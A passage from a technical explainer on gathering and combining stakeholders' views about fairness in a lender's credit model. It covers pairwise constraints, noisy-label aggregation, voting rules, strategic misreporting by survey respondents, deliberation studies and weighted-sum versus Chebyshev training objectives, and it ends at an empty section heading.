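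Limiting each person's influence without judging their opinions would be safer. If all 58 people had the same total weight, the malicious participant's share of the training data would fall from 5% to 0.9%, however many decisions they marked. Showing the applications in random order would reduce duplicate cases, and repeating a few applications would reveal people who mark at random. None of these measures prevents honest participants from exaggerating to get their way, a problem that also affects voting rules.

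### Using pairwise judgments as constraints

Feedback on a single decision mixes the question of whether the applicant deserves a loan with the question of whether the lender has treated them differently from others. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) separates the two by asking stakeholders about pairs of applicants. For each pair, a stakeholder chooses one of four answers: the model should treat them alike, the first should do at least as well as the second, the second should do at least as well as the first, or the model may treat them differently without restriction. The labels still come from recorded outcomes, and the answers only limit how the model may use them.

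Suppose the model would accept a clerk with a probability of 80% and a nurse with a probability of 50%, and 60% of stakeholders say the nurse should do at least as well. Jung and colleagues look for the most accurate model that keeps violations like this small. For every pair of applicants i and j, they require

P(i accepted) − P(j accepted) ≤ γ + α_ij,

and they require the average of w_ij × α_ij, over all the pairs in the questionnaire, to be at most η. Here w_ij is the share of stakeholders who say that j should do at least as well as i. The lender chooses γ, the difference it will tolerate in any pair, and η, the average violation it will tolerate beyond that. The algorithm chooses α_ij, the extra violation for each pair.

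If γ is 0.1, the gap of 0.3 between the clerk and the nurse exceeds the tolerance by 0.2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.12. If the questionnaire covers ten pairs and the model violates no other constraint, the average is 0.012. The lender may use this model if η is 0.02 but not if it is 0.01.

The algorithm works like a game between two players. One player sets penalties and raises them for pairs that the model treats too differently. The other trains a new model to minimise errors plus penalties. A penalty on the clerk–nurse pair counts against accepting the clerk and in favour of accepting the nurse, so the second player can use ordinary software for training with unequally weighted errors. After many rounds, the algorithm combines the models from every round. If 700 of 1,000 models accept an applicant, that person has a 70% chance of a loan.

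Jung and colleagues prove that the combined model has an error rate within 2ν of the best possible one that meets the constraints. The model may exceed the tolerance for a pair by at most (1 + 2ν)/C, where ν and C are settings that control the trade-off between precision and computing time. With 1,000 applicants, ν = 0.05 and a permitted excess of 0.05 on both kinds of constraint, the guarantee requires more than seven million rounds. It also assumes that each round finds the best possible model. In practice, the researchers used a faster approximation, and their algorithm converged within 1,000 rounds.

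Disagreement has a milder effect here than it does with flipped labels. If 30 people say the nurse should do at least as well as the clerk and 28 say the reverse, giving both the same chance satisfies all 58. If the 28 want no constraint instead, the constraint from the 30 still counts, but with a weight of 0.52. A model that gives everyone the same chance satisfies every possible set of answers, so the constraints can always be met together, although they can make the model useless.

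The researchers tried this with 43 undergraduates and data on COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants, without their outcomes, and said whether the model should treat the two alike. The study left out the two options for saying that one defendant should do at least as well as the other. The researchers then trained models that satisfied each student's constraints with different values of γ.

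The loss of accuracy varied greatly from student to student. Some students' constraints allowed large reductions in unfairness with a slight increase in errors, while others' lowered the model's accuracy almost to that of guessing. With γ at 0.3, students who imposed more constraints generally got less accurate models (a correlation of 0.69). But even among students with about 16 constraints each, the error rate varied by nearly eight percentage points.

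Jung and colleagues also combined all 1,432 constraints. They could reach the lowest possible error rate with an average violation of about 25%, and concluded that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. This may be less encouraging than it sounds, because their formal definition turns "treat these two alike" into two constraints, one in each direction, and a model that predicts different outcomes for the two people breaks only one of them. If a model predicts reoffending for half of all defendants, it will predict different outcomes for the two people in about half of all random pairs. It would therefore break about 25% of the constraints even if the students had picked their pairs at random.

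The method has other drawbacks for a lender. It can satisfy a constraint by refusing both applicants, and some people may object to deciding loans by lottery. The students in the study were not defendants, and the researchers measured the results on the training data. Jung and colleagues call the findings preliminary and do not suggest using them to change COMPAS.

### Merging noisy marks under a parity constraint

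A lender that prefers marks on single applications could merge each application's marks into one label before training. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* that a simple majority vote can widen the gap in acceptance rates between groups. If each marker would accept 60% of group A and 50% of group B, and their marks within each group are independent, a majority of three markers accepts 65% of group A and 50% of group B. The gap grows from 10 points to 15, and with 11 markers it reaches 25. This happens because majority voting cancels out random differences between markers but reinforces the biases they share.

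If each case has a correct answer and the markers are good enough, the gap eventually approaches the gap in the correct answers as the crowd grows. The condition on markers can be demanding. If some markers are always wrong and the competent ones are right at least 80% of the time, Singer and colleagues' guarantee for majority voting requires more than 62.5% of the crowd to be competent. If the competent markers are right only 60% of the time, it requires more than 83%. A Bayesian vote, which weights markers by their accuracy, needs much weaker conditions because it can reverse the answers of someone who is reliably wrong, but each marker's accuracy must be known or estimated.

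The FairCrowd method takes the estimated probability that "accept" is correct for each case, which can simply be the share of markers who chose it. It then sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the acceptance rates differ by no more than a chosen amount, ε. With two equally large groups, the cut-offs are 0.5 + β and 0.5 − β, and the algorithm finds the β that meets the limit with the fewest expected errors. It accepts cases that fall exactly on the cut-off with a certain probability. Such ties are common because five markers can produce only six different shares.

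Suppose five people mark each of 100 applicants per group, with these results:

| Votes to accept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Group B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A majority vote accepts 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. If ε is 0.05, the best β is 0.1, so the cut-offs are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. The 20 applicants in group A with three votes and the 20 in group B with two votes are now ties. The lender could accept five of the tied applicants in group A and none in group B, for totals of 45 and 40. Or it could accept all 20 in group A and 15 in group B, for totals of 60 and 55. Both options have the same gap and the same expected number of errors. Singer and colleagues' rule for ties chooses the smallest acceptance probabilities, which gives 45 and 40. A lender that can afford more loans may prefer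 60 and 55, because the other option denies loans to 15 people in group A whom the majority vote accepted, without giving any more loans to group B.

The researchers tested FairCrowd on synthetic data and three real datasets: crowd workers' predictions of reoffending, and two collections of online comments that people had rated for toxicity or hate speech. They compared it with a version of massaging, the relabelling method. FairCrowd generally produced more accurate labels at the same level of parity, especially under strict limits, although the gap was smaller on the hate-speech data. Both methods took less than two seconds, while a third did not finish within 30 hours on the two collections of comments. Stricter limits usually reduced accuracy, but FairCrowd's results with majority voting remained stable on the reoffending data.

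These experiments measure the quality of the merged labels, not of a model trained on them. A US lender can't use different cut-offs for men and women in its scoring system, and would also have to check whether it could legally use them to create training labels.

The method also assumes that every case has a correct answer that the markers are trying to report. That makes sense for predictions of reoffending, which researchers can check later. But the question of whether a refusal is fair may have no correct answer, so treating the minority's marks as errors would repeat the practice that Munir and colleagues criticise. FairCrowd also enforces demographic parity whether or not the markers want it. In Taka and colleagues' second study, only 25 of 66 participants chose the statement about fairness between groups.

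## Combining conflicting preferences

The lender now has each person's preference weights, or at least their ranking of the three models. People disagree, but the lender can use only one model. The choice of aggregation rule can matter as much as the survey answers, because the same answers can lead to different models under different rules.

### The main rules

The simplest rule is to average everyone's weights and pick the model that scores best under the average. A person's score for a model is the sum of the measures, each multiplied by that person's weight on it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) includes a short proof that the score under the average weights therefore equals the average of everyone's scores. This means that averaging maximises total satisfaction, as a utilitarian would want. It takes account of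 how strongly people feel, but it guarantees no one a minimum level of satisfaction, so small gains for many people can outweigh a heavy loss for a few.

A majority vote compares the models in pairs, and a model wins if more people prefer it than prefer its rival in every pairing. The rule needs only rankings, so nobody gains influence by stating extreme weights. But it ignores how much people care, and sometimes no model wins. With only two models, there is a strong argument for majority rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains Kenneth May's 1952 proof that only majority rule works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets extra support count in an option's favour. It also describes an argument for unequal votes, which is that when some people have more at stake, weighting votes in proportion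 to the stakes gives the highest total satisfaction. A loan applicant, for example, usually has more at stake than a member of the public.

The Borda count gives points for each place in a person's ranking. With three models, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. It rewards models that many people find acceptable, even if few rank them first. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which concerns job matching, notes that methods based on pairwise majorities favour majority winners, whereas the Borda count tends to favour niche objectives as well. The Borda count's weakness is that a model's points depend on which other models are on the list.

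Maximin scores each model by how satisfied its least satisfied group is, then picks the model with the highest score. This protects the worst-off group but ignores group size, so a group with 1% of the people can overrule the other 99%.

The Nash product multiplies people's scores instead of adding them. Raising someone's score from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, as does raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, so the rule favours people with low scores without ignoring everyone else. But a single score of zero eliminates a model. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025), a study of choosing committees, avoids this by adding 1 to each score before multiplying.

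Group quotas fix each group's share of the decision in advance, regardless of the group's size. This protects small groups but gives individuals unequal influence, and someone has to define the groups.

### A vote on the three models

Suppose the lender's stakeholders fall into three groups. The accuracy group (65%) puts a weight of 0.9 on accuracy, 0 on DPR and 0.1 on EOD. In the same order, the parity group (20%) has weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the opportunity group (15%) has weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The lender rescales each measure so that the worst of the three models gets 0 and the best gets 1. Model 1 scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on the other two measures. Model 2 scores 0.5 on accuracy, 0.39 on DPR and 1 on EOD. Model 3 scores 1 on DPR and 0 on the other two.

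| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy group's score | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Parity group's score | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Opportunity group's score | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Average of all people | **0.62** | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Borda points per 100 people | **137.5** | 115 | 47.5 |
| Lowest group score (maximin) | 0.10 | **0.46** | 0 |
| Nash product, per person | 0.42 | **0.57** | 0 |
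| Average with equal group quotas | 0.37 | **0.63** | 0.30 |

Model 1 has the highest average score and wins the Borda count. It also wins a majority vote, since 65% of people like it best. Model 2 wins under maximin, the Nash product and equal quotas. Model 1 gives both minority groups a score of 0.10, while Model 2 gives every group at least 0.46.

Small changes in the group sizes would reverse some of these results. If the accuracy group made up less than 61% of the total and the other two grew in proportion, Model 2 would have the higher average. Even if the true shares are exactly those above, Model 2 would have the higher average in about one in eight random samples of 200 people. If the accuracy group shrank to 53% and the parity group grew to 32%, Model 2 would win the Borda count by 115 points to 113.5, although a majority would still prefer Model 1.

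A lender that doesn't want to consider only the average or only the worst-off can combine the two. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) uses a rule with a single parameter that shifts priority from the group average towards the worst-off person. Under a simpler rule that weights the average score and the lowest group score, Model 2 scores higher than Model 1 once the lowest score gets more than 9% of the weight.

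*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests using preferences mainly to exclude socially undesirable designs, for instance through a proportional veto. In a simple version, any third of the people could strike out one of the three models. The accuracy group, just short of two thirds, could strike out only one and would choose Model 3. The other two groups, with 35% between them, could agree to strike out Model 1, which would leave Model 2.

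### Choosing the units

Now suppose the lender skips the rescaling and uses accuracy as a fraction, DPR unchanged and 1 minus the EOD, so that higher is better on all three. These measures also run from 0 to 1, and everyone's stated weights stay the same. The average scores are now 0.770 for Model 1, 0.830 for Model 2 and 0.829 for Model 3. Model 2 ranks first, and Model 1 drops from first place to last.

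The models differ by only 0.06 in accuracy but by 0.55 in DPR. The average weights are 0.62 on accuracy and 0.175 on DPR. Before rescaling, the gap between the best and worst models is therefore worth 0.04 points for accuracy and 0.10 for DPR. Rescaling multiplies the influence of accuracy by about 17 and that of DPR by less than two.

Both versions are reasonable. Someone who gives accuracy a weight of 0.9 might be thinking of the six-point difference between these models or of the difference between a useless model and a perfect one. The lender has to decide which to assume. That is a value choice, even if it looks like data preparation, because in this case it determines who gets loans.

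Another flaw of rescaling to the best and worst available models is that irrelevant models can change the result. Suppose a developer adds a fourth model with 78% accuracy and the same DPR and EOD as Model 1. Nobody would choose it, since Model 1 is at least as good on every metric. But it widens the accuracy scale from six points to seven, which raises Model 2's accuracy score from 0.50 to 0.57 and its average from 0.58 to 0.63. Model 2 now beats Model 1, whose average is still 0.62. A developer who wanted Model 2 to win could add such a model on purpose.

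Estimating weights from choices avoids part of the problem because those weights have units. The loan officer in the earlier example valued accuracy at 0.3 per percentage point, or 1.8 over the six points between Models 1 and 3. The lender can convert between the two figures without changing the officer's preferences. This advantage is lost if someone removes the units, for example by scaling everyone's largest weight to 1.

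Even with the right units for each measure, the lender still has to put different people's scores on a common scale. One convention, used in the example, makes each person's weights add up to 1. Another gives each person's favourite model a score of 1 and their least favourite a score of 0, so that everyone has the same amount to gain or lose. Under this convention Model 2 wins by 0.651 to 0.650. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* uses a third, dividing each person's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, which puts Model 1 ahead by 0.69 to 0.67. No survey can show which convention is right, because each reflects a different view of what it means to count people equally. The Nash product avoids some of this difficulty, because multiplying all of one person's scores by a constant changes every model's product by the same factor and leaves the winner the same.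 But it still depends on what counts as zero, and if 1 is added to each score before the scores are multiplied together, rescaling one person's original scores can change the winner.

A lender who weights all the measures equally still has to decide which measures to include. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) imagines an agent for each measure who cares only about that measure, and defends a procedure that gives all the agents' interests equal consideration. With equal weights on the rescaled measures, the lender would choose Model 2, which scores 0.63 against 0.33 for each of the others. But if the lender added the AOD, which is closely related to the EOD, that kind of fairness would count twice.

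It is sensible for the lender to fix the scale before collecting any answers and keep it when the list of models changes. The lender can then recalculate the result under a few other reasonable scales. If the winning model changes, as it does here, the lender should say so instead of presenting the result as what the public wants.

### Exaggerated answers

People who know the rule may do better by lying. Suppose the lender averages rescaled scores, as in the first calculation. The parity group's favourite, Model 3, has no chance, but the group prefers Model 2 to Model 1. If its members falsely claim to care only about EOD, Model 2's average rises to 0.69 and Model 1's falls to 0.60, so Model 2 wins. Not all of them would have to lie, since about 48 people would be enough in a survey of 837.

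The other groups can respond. If the accuracy group claims to care only about accuracy, Model 1 leads again, by 0.665 to 0.658. If the opportunity group then claims to care only about EOD, Model 2 wins again, by 0.675 to 0.650. By then every group has exaggerated as much as it usefully can, and the average weight on DPR is zero, although a fifth of the people care most about DPR. This outcome may be reasonable for the choice between the three models, but the weights are now useless for training next year's model.

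In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for a method that trains AI systems, such as chatbots, on people's choices between outputs. Their mathematics applies fairly directly to the lender, because they also assume that each person has a weight for each feature and chooses according to the discrete choice model. They prove that two existing methods can reward lying, one that maximises average satisfaction and one that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off person. In the worst case, one dishonest person can make the averaging method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, this person disagrees with everybody else and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the liar, really cares about.

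A rule that never rewards lying can also lower average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with k people, any such rule can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average. We can infer little about an ordinary survey from this worst case, but it means that no rule can guarantee both honesty and a good average result in every situation.

Their proposed compromise takes the median of people's weights on each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. An extreme answer moves a median no further than a moderate answer on the same side. In the lender's case, the medians are 0.9, 0 and 0.1, which are exactly the accuracy group's weights. The other groups, who make up 35% of the people, cannot change these medians whatever they answer, so the median prevents manipulation here by ignoring them. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the developer can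 set each feature independently of the others, which a lender cannot do if it has to give up accuracy to improve its DPR.

Voters can manipulate rankings as well. If the parity and opportunity groups both put Model 2 first and Model 1 last, Model 2 would win the Borda count by 135 points to 130. A lender that fits one set of weights to everyone's answers is learning from pooled choices, and may be using something like a Borda count without realising it. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a finding that standard methods of this kind implicitly combine people's choices that way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests several defences, including using rules based on pairwise majorities, modelling different groups separately and asking people for more than a choice between two options.

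How much stakeholders are likely to lie about their preferences depends on the setting. Crowd workers judging an imaginary job-matching system have little reason to lie, but an association of lenders that helps set a standard has a reason to lie and can coordinate its members' answers.

### What the impossibility theorems imply

Two famous theorems might seem to show that combining preferences is hopeless. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the first in 1951. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and it shows that no rule meets five conditions:

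- The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and consistent, so it never runs in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Majority voting fails the second condition. Suppose a third of stakeholders have the accuracy group's weights, a third have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on accuracy, DPR and EOD, and a third have weights of 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The three groups rank the models 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, from best to worst. Two thirds of stakeholders then prefer Model 1 to Model 2, two thirds prefer Model 2 to Model 3, and two thirds prefer Model 3 to Model 1. Whichever model the lender picks, there is another that two thirds of stakeholders prefer.

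The Borda count avoids circles but fails the fourth condition, because moving a third model up or down people's rankings can reverse the order of the other two. The lender therefore has to give up at least one of the conditions if it uses rankings alone.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Averaging people's weights, for example, picks Model 2 in the circular example. But weights help only if the lender can compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless, while the economist Amartya Sen concluded from the theorem that good collective decisions need them. Most methods in this field implicitly rely on these comparisons. If the lender does too, it has to defend a common scale, with the difficulties described above.

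Even under the theorem, real preferences may never form a circle. The three models have a natural order, since accuracy falls and DPR rises from Model 1 to Model 3. If everyone has a favourite and likes the other models less the further they are from it in this order, a majority vote has a stable winner, the median person's favourite. All three groups in the original vote fit this pattern, but the people in the circular example who rank the models 3-1-2 do not, because they put the middle model last. The lender can check its survey for such rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, limited evidence from experiments in which people discussed an issue before voting is consistent with discussion bringing preferences closer to this pattern.

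The second theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, is about lying. Any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance must let one person decide the result, allow at most two possible winners, or sometimes reward a false ranking. A majority vote between two models therefore gives no one a reason to lie, but whoever chose those two from a longer list has already made much of the decision.

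Under this theorem, some combination of preferences will give someone an opportunity to gain by lying. The opportunity may be rare, people may not notice it, and some rules may be more vulnerable than others. In the original vote, no group can improve its result under majority rule by lying, because 65% of the people already have their favourite model.

### Grouping people by their answers

The vote above relied on knowing the three groups. Nobody in the example cares mostly about accuracy and a bit about everything else, but the lender might have imagined a typical stakeholder who does if it had looked only at the average weights of 0.62, 0.175 and 0.205.

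If the lender first clusters people by their weights, as Yokota and Nakao did when they found their five clusters, such differences stay visible. The lender can then apply maximin or quotas to its own clusters instead of to groups defined by age or occupation.

Clusters are an unreliable basis for dividing influence, however. If each of the five clusters had an equal say, one person in the smallest (22 people) would count as much as 17 people in the largest (377). A group would also double its influence if the software happened to split it into two clusters. Under maximin, a small cluster of people who answered carelessly could decide the result. It is safer to use clusters to find out who disagrees, and then check with new questions or a new sample that the disagreement is real.

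Yokota and Nakao's credit-default tool groups stakeholders by role, estimates the most desirable model for each group, and selects the model that best fits everyone's combined preferences. Yokota and Nakao have not yet compared majority voting, weighted scoring and giving priority to particular groups as ways to combine these preferences.

### Choosing a jury

Who is in the deciding group matters just as much when people judge individual cases. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed a method that makes a developer state the group's composition openly. They applied it to online comments, where people often disagree about what is toxic. Their data contained 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280.

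A standard model learns one answer for each comment, which mostly reflects the views of the largest group of raters. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a new comment, using the comment's text, the rater's past ratings and the groups the rater belongs to. The developer then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men, or three Black jurors. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. It also reports how many of the juries would have decided differently.

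The predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. The improvement was greatest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, which means much of the improvement came from treating raters as individuals.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the pool of raters and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, switching from the standard model to a moderator's jury changed 13.6% of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic. The changes were concentrated among comments the original raters had disagreed about. These results show that a jury's composition affects decisions in practice, but not that the new decisions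 were better. The figure for non-binary members also points to a risk of quotas, which is that when a group is rare in the data, the same few people repeatedly fill its seats and their personal quirks are treated as the group's opinion.

The software can also search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision. This test is useful for the lender's choice of model too. A jury of 12 that matches the stakeholders as closely as possible has eight members from the accuracy group and two from each of the others, and Model 1 wins on average score. Moving one seat from the accuracy group to the parity group makes Model 2 win. If the lender published this result, critics would have something specific to dispute.

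Jury learning doesn't settle who should choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude a relevant group or use the jury's decision to avoid responsibility, and they recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try alternatives. Their software can also vary the jury with the case, for instance by adding women when a comment concerns women. A lender should be wary of copying this, because choosing jurors by an applicant's sex would bring a protected characteristic into the decision. The method also predicts what each juror would say alone, so it leaves out the discussion in which people could learn from each other or invent a compromise.

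### Reaching agreement by discussion

Luo and colleagues tested discussion directly in their credit study, EARN Fairness (Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate). The 18 lay participants, aged 18 to 47, each received a £20 voucher for two one-hour sessions. The model predicted good or bad credit from a well-known German dataset of 1,000 people and was 76% accurate on test cases.

In the first session, each person worked one-on-one with a researcher, using an interactive tool that explained the eight measures. Five compare groups: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds, equal false-positive rates and equal shares of correct predictions among the people accepted. A sixth, conditional statistical parity, compares acceptance rates only among people who share a relevant trait, such as type of job. The last two, consistency and counterfactual fairness, concern individuals. Participants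 could look up the applicants behind each number and apply the group measures to subgroups such as young women. They then ranked their top three measures, set limits on unfairness and explained their reasons.

Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, six ranked counterfactual fairness first and five ranked consistency first. These counts include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. One person chose equal opportunity and another chose equalised odds. Nobody chose demographic parity, the measure behind the four-fifths rule. Those who favoured conditional statistical parity often said that jobs and savings are legitimate reasons to treat people differently. On average, participants would tolerate a gap of 9% between groups and 13% between subgroups, but no two people set the same combination of limits.

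The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar preferences so that each team would have differences to negotiate. One person didn't attend, which left the third team with five. Each team could choose how to reach its decision, but the decision had to be unanimous. The researchers planned to use a Borda vote if a team couldn't agree, but never needed to.

Team 1 eliminated options by majority vote. It chose subgroups over whole groups, dropped the three least popular measures and narrowed the rest to conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. The team then split three to three between these two. After a long discussion, it agreed to use conditional statistical parity first and counterfactual fairness as a backup. One member suggested that if someone complained, the lender could use the second measure "to judge him a second time".

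Everyone on Team 2 first presented their top three measures, but nobody changed their mind. The team then tried to vote on a joint list, but the vote failed because members would accept only a unanimous result. One member then proposed conditional statistical parity followed by a measure of individual fairness. Most wanted counterfactual fairness as the individual measure, one person wanted consistency as well, and the team included both.

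Team 3 held a debate in which three members supported counterfactual fairness and two supported conditional statistical parity. One speaker on each side did most of the talking. The team accepted the larger side's argument that the lender should remove bias first and consider qualifications afterwards, and adopted the same two measures as Team 1, but in the opposite order.

All three teams reached agreement by combining measures in ways that weren't on the original list. A survey with fixed options could not have produced these compromises. Discussion also led the teams to choose different measures than a vote would have. Luo and colleagues calculated how a vote would have turned out, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Conditional statistical parity got 36 points, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Yet every team adopted counterfactual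 fairness and only one kept consistency. A member of Team 1 argued against consistency because it would be hard to explain which applicants count as neighbours, a practical objection that a points total would not reflect.

The agreements disadvantaged people in the minority. Two people lost their first choices, equal opportunity and equalised odds, in one case because the team had agreed to drop unpopular options. In Team 3, quieter members had less influence on the result. Because the goal was unanimity, some people may also have given in without being convinced.

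Teams can also easily end an argument by adding a second measure without resolving the disagreement. The agreements rank the measures but don't weight them, so a developer can't tell from them how much conditional statistical parity to give up for a small gain in counterfactual fairness, or how much accuracy to give up for either. Participants had set limits individually, but the teams negotiated only over measures. The participants were also all potential applicants, so nobody in the negotiations had to pay for bad loans.

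The tool's version of counterfactual fairness may be a weaker safeguard than the teams believed. Several of the same researchers define it in *I think this is fair* as a decision staying the same when only the protected attribute changes. A model that never uses the attribute passes automatically, even if it relies on a close substitute for it. One participant in the EARN study noticed that changing the attributes made little difference to the predictions. A US lender, which can't use most protected characteristics in its scoring system, would satisfy this half of the agreement without doing anything.

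*I think this is fair* also suggests that agreement would be harder to reach in a larger study. Its participants wanted to protect features well beyond those the law protects, chose different fairness measures for different features, and sometimes preferred to design their own measures. Before the lender can combine such answers, someone has to reduce them to a common set of questions.

### Cost and scale

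The EARN study cost £360 in vouchers and took 21 hours of sessions with a researcher present, plus the time to transcribe and analyse about 24 hours of recordings. Yokota and Nakao's survey cost about $2,000 for 837 usable responses, which took 18 minutes each with no researcher present. Putting 837 people through the EARN process would cost almost £17,000 in vouchers and take about 980 hours of researchers' time, roughly half a year of full-time work. It would also produce 140 separate team agreements, which the lender would then have to combine.

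Luo and colleagues think the individual sessions could take place online without a researcher, but regard negotiation among hundreds or thousands of people as an open problem. They mention that stakeholders could choose representatives. Software might also help. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps a group write a joint statement. It generates many candidate statements, simulates an election among them and returns the winner to the participants for comment. The designers have to pick a voting rule for the election, and a different rule could give minority views more influence. The system also needs to predict everyone's preferences about equally well, or it will represent some people better than others.

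The two approaches suit different parts of the lender's problem. A few small teams, including loan officers and refused applicants, could decide which measures to list, what scale to use and whether any group needs a guaranteed minimum. These decisions require explanation and argument but not a large sample. A survey could then estimate how many people hold each view and how much accuracy they would give up, since 17 people are too few for that. This order also lets people choose the rule before anyone knows which model it favours.

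## Training or selecting a model with several objectives

Once the lender has collective weights, it can use them to score models it has already built and select the best, or it can use them during training to search for the best model directly. Selecting from three candidates is easy, but training a neural network for several objectives requires a method for deciding how to change its adjustable parameters, which can number in the thousands.

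### Weighted sums

The most common method adds the objectives together. If J₁ to Jₖ are losses, such as prediction error and unfairness, where lower is better, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

w₁J₁(θ) + w₂J₂(θ) + … + wₖJₖ(θ).

According to *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2020), almost all fairness methods that act during training combine the objectives into one, usually by minimising error plus a constant times unfairness. Any standard training software can handle this weighted sum, and each run produces one model.

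The method has a well-known weakness. If the lender's stakeholders cared only about accuracy and DPR, no weights would select Model 2, although neither of the other models is better on both measures. On the rescaled measures, Model 1 scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on DPR, Model 2 scores 0.50 and 0.39, and Model 3 scores 0 and 1. With a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on DPR, Model 1's total is w and Model 3's is 1 − w, so one of them always gets at least 0.5. Model 2's total is less than 0.5 unless accuracy has all the weight, in which case Model 2 gets 0.5 and Model 1 gets 1. Changing the units doesn't help, because it has the same effect as changing the weights.

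A weighted sum of accuracy and DPR never selects Model 2, because the second step towards parity raises the DPR more than the first for the same loss of accuracy. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 lowers accuracy by three points and raises the DPR by 0.22. Moving on to Model 3 lowers accuracy by another three points and raises the DPR by 0.33. Anyone who trades accuracy for DPR at a constant rate and accepts the first step will also accept the second. On a graph of the two measures, Model 2 lies where the Pareto front, the line formed by the Pareto-optimal models, curves inward, and weighted sums can't select models there. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that even for linear models trained on several tasks at once, weighted sums can't in general find the whole front.

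Skipping Model 2 is correct for people who trade one measure for another at constant rates, as the discrete choice model assumes. It is wrong for someone who would give up a little accuracy to avoid a DPR of 0.45 but values each further improvement less. The lender can check by showing people all three models with only these two measures. If many of them rank Model 2 first, a weighted sum misrepresents their preferences.

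### Limits and worst shortfalls

Another method optimises one measure and sets limits on the others, for example

maximise accuracy, subject to DPR ≥ 0.6 and EOD ≤ 0.05.

This selects Model 2. During training, the software can enforce a limit by adding a penalty that grows while the model exceeds the limit, much as Jung and colleagues' algorithm does for pairs of applicants. Limits suit legal requirements and anything else stakeholders refuse to trade away.

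However, people must choose the limits without knowing what is achievable. If the lender demands a DPR of at least 0.8 and an EOD of at most 0.05, none of its models qualifies. Small changes to the limits can also have large effects. Model 2's DPR is 0.667, so raising the limit on DPR alone from 0.66 to 0.67 would replace Model 2 with Model 3 and reduce accuracy by three points.

Chebyshev scalarisation minimises the worst shortfall. It looks for the parameters that minimise

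max over i of wᵢ(Jᵢ(θ) − zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the lowest value that loss i can reach when nothing else matters. For the lender's models, the shortfall is the distance from the best available score on the rescaled measure.

| | Shortfall on accuracy | Shortfall on DPR | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.61 | **0.61** |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the two weights add up to 1, Model 2 ranks first with any weight on accuracy from 0.38 to 0.66, including equal weights. Wei and Niethammer explain that each Pareto-optimal model can be reached with some set of weights, and that the method takes no more computing than a weighted sum.

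Chebyshev scalarisation counts only the worst shortfall, so it can ignore improvements on other objectives. A model with Model 2's DPR but only 81.5% accuracy would tie with Model 2, because its worst shortfall is also 0.61. A second step can break such ties by choosing the tied model with the smallest total shortfall. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with ordered steps like these because weighted sums can miss good solutions to its problem. It aims for equal decisions between groups, equal consequences of those decisions, and a high overall benefit. In data from a job-training programme, it found that one group was almost 20% less likely than another to get an internship. The paper reports greater fairness in both decisions and consequences, with a modest loss of revenue in an insurance example.

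The lender can't use its survey weights in the Chebyshev formula, though. Those weights are exchange rates between measures, whereas a Chebyshev weight measures how serious a shortfall on one measure is compared with a shortfall on another. A lender that wants to use the formula should ask people about shortfalls, or test which of the two formulas better predicts their choices.

### Flipping a coin for each applicant

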